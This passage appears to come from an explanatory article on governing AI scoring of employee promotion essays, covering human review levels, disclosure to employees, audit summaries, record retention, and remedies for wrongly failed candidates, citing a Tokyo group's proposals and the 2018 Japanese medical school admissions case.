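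Level 3 protects people from undeserved fails but does not catch undeserved passes, so the examiners should also read a sample of passing essays, particularly those just above the cut-off. At level 4, people step in only for complaints and similar cases. The group considers this an option for internal transfers because companies often decide these without consulting the employee. That practice is a poor reason to give employees less protection when a model contributes to the decision.

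### What employees should see

高野 and colleagues want companies to explain beforehand where they use AI, why, and whether its output decides the result or only informs it. Companies should name any factor that people would not expect to count, such as handwriting. Afterwards, people should receive their results in words rather than as a number alone, and learn how to request a new evaluation. The request would have to say what is unreasonable about the result, which keeps the number of requests manageable. Employees can do this only if they can see the text the model received, the mark for each criterion and the reasons.

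Employees also need a summary of the audit that gives the model version, the typical error, the share of essays near the cut-off whose result changed on rescoring, the errors and pass rates by group, and the number of successful appeals. The company should combine or withhold figures for very small groups, because publishing a pass rate of zero for a group of three reveals that all three failed.

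Employers may have a legal reason not to publish such a summary. National Law Review advises them to analyse their workforce data under attorney–client privilege, because candid findings can otherwise become evidence in a lawsuit. But employees can't learn much from a confidential audit. A company could publish the measurements and keep its lawyers' advice about them private.

Record-keeping raises a similar conflict. The Tokyo group recommends that companies delete results they no longer need, or keep as few as possible, to reduce people's unease. But an auditor needs old essays, scores and group data to detect a fault that builds up over several years. Keeping the records for a fixed period and giving access to auditors but not managers would largely address both concerns.

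If an audit finds a fault, the people already affected should get a remedy. 高野 and colleagues distinguish compensation from giving people the result they should have had. Their example of the second is the Japanese medical schools that had marked down female applicants, a practice exposed in 2018. Wrongly rejected applicants were later offered places, and a newspaper headline cited by 高野 and colleagues puts the number of late admissions at 43 across eight universities. The equivalent for the company would be to have examiners read every essay the fault could have affected and to promote the employees who should have passed, with back pay from the date of the original decision.
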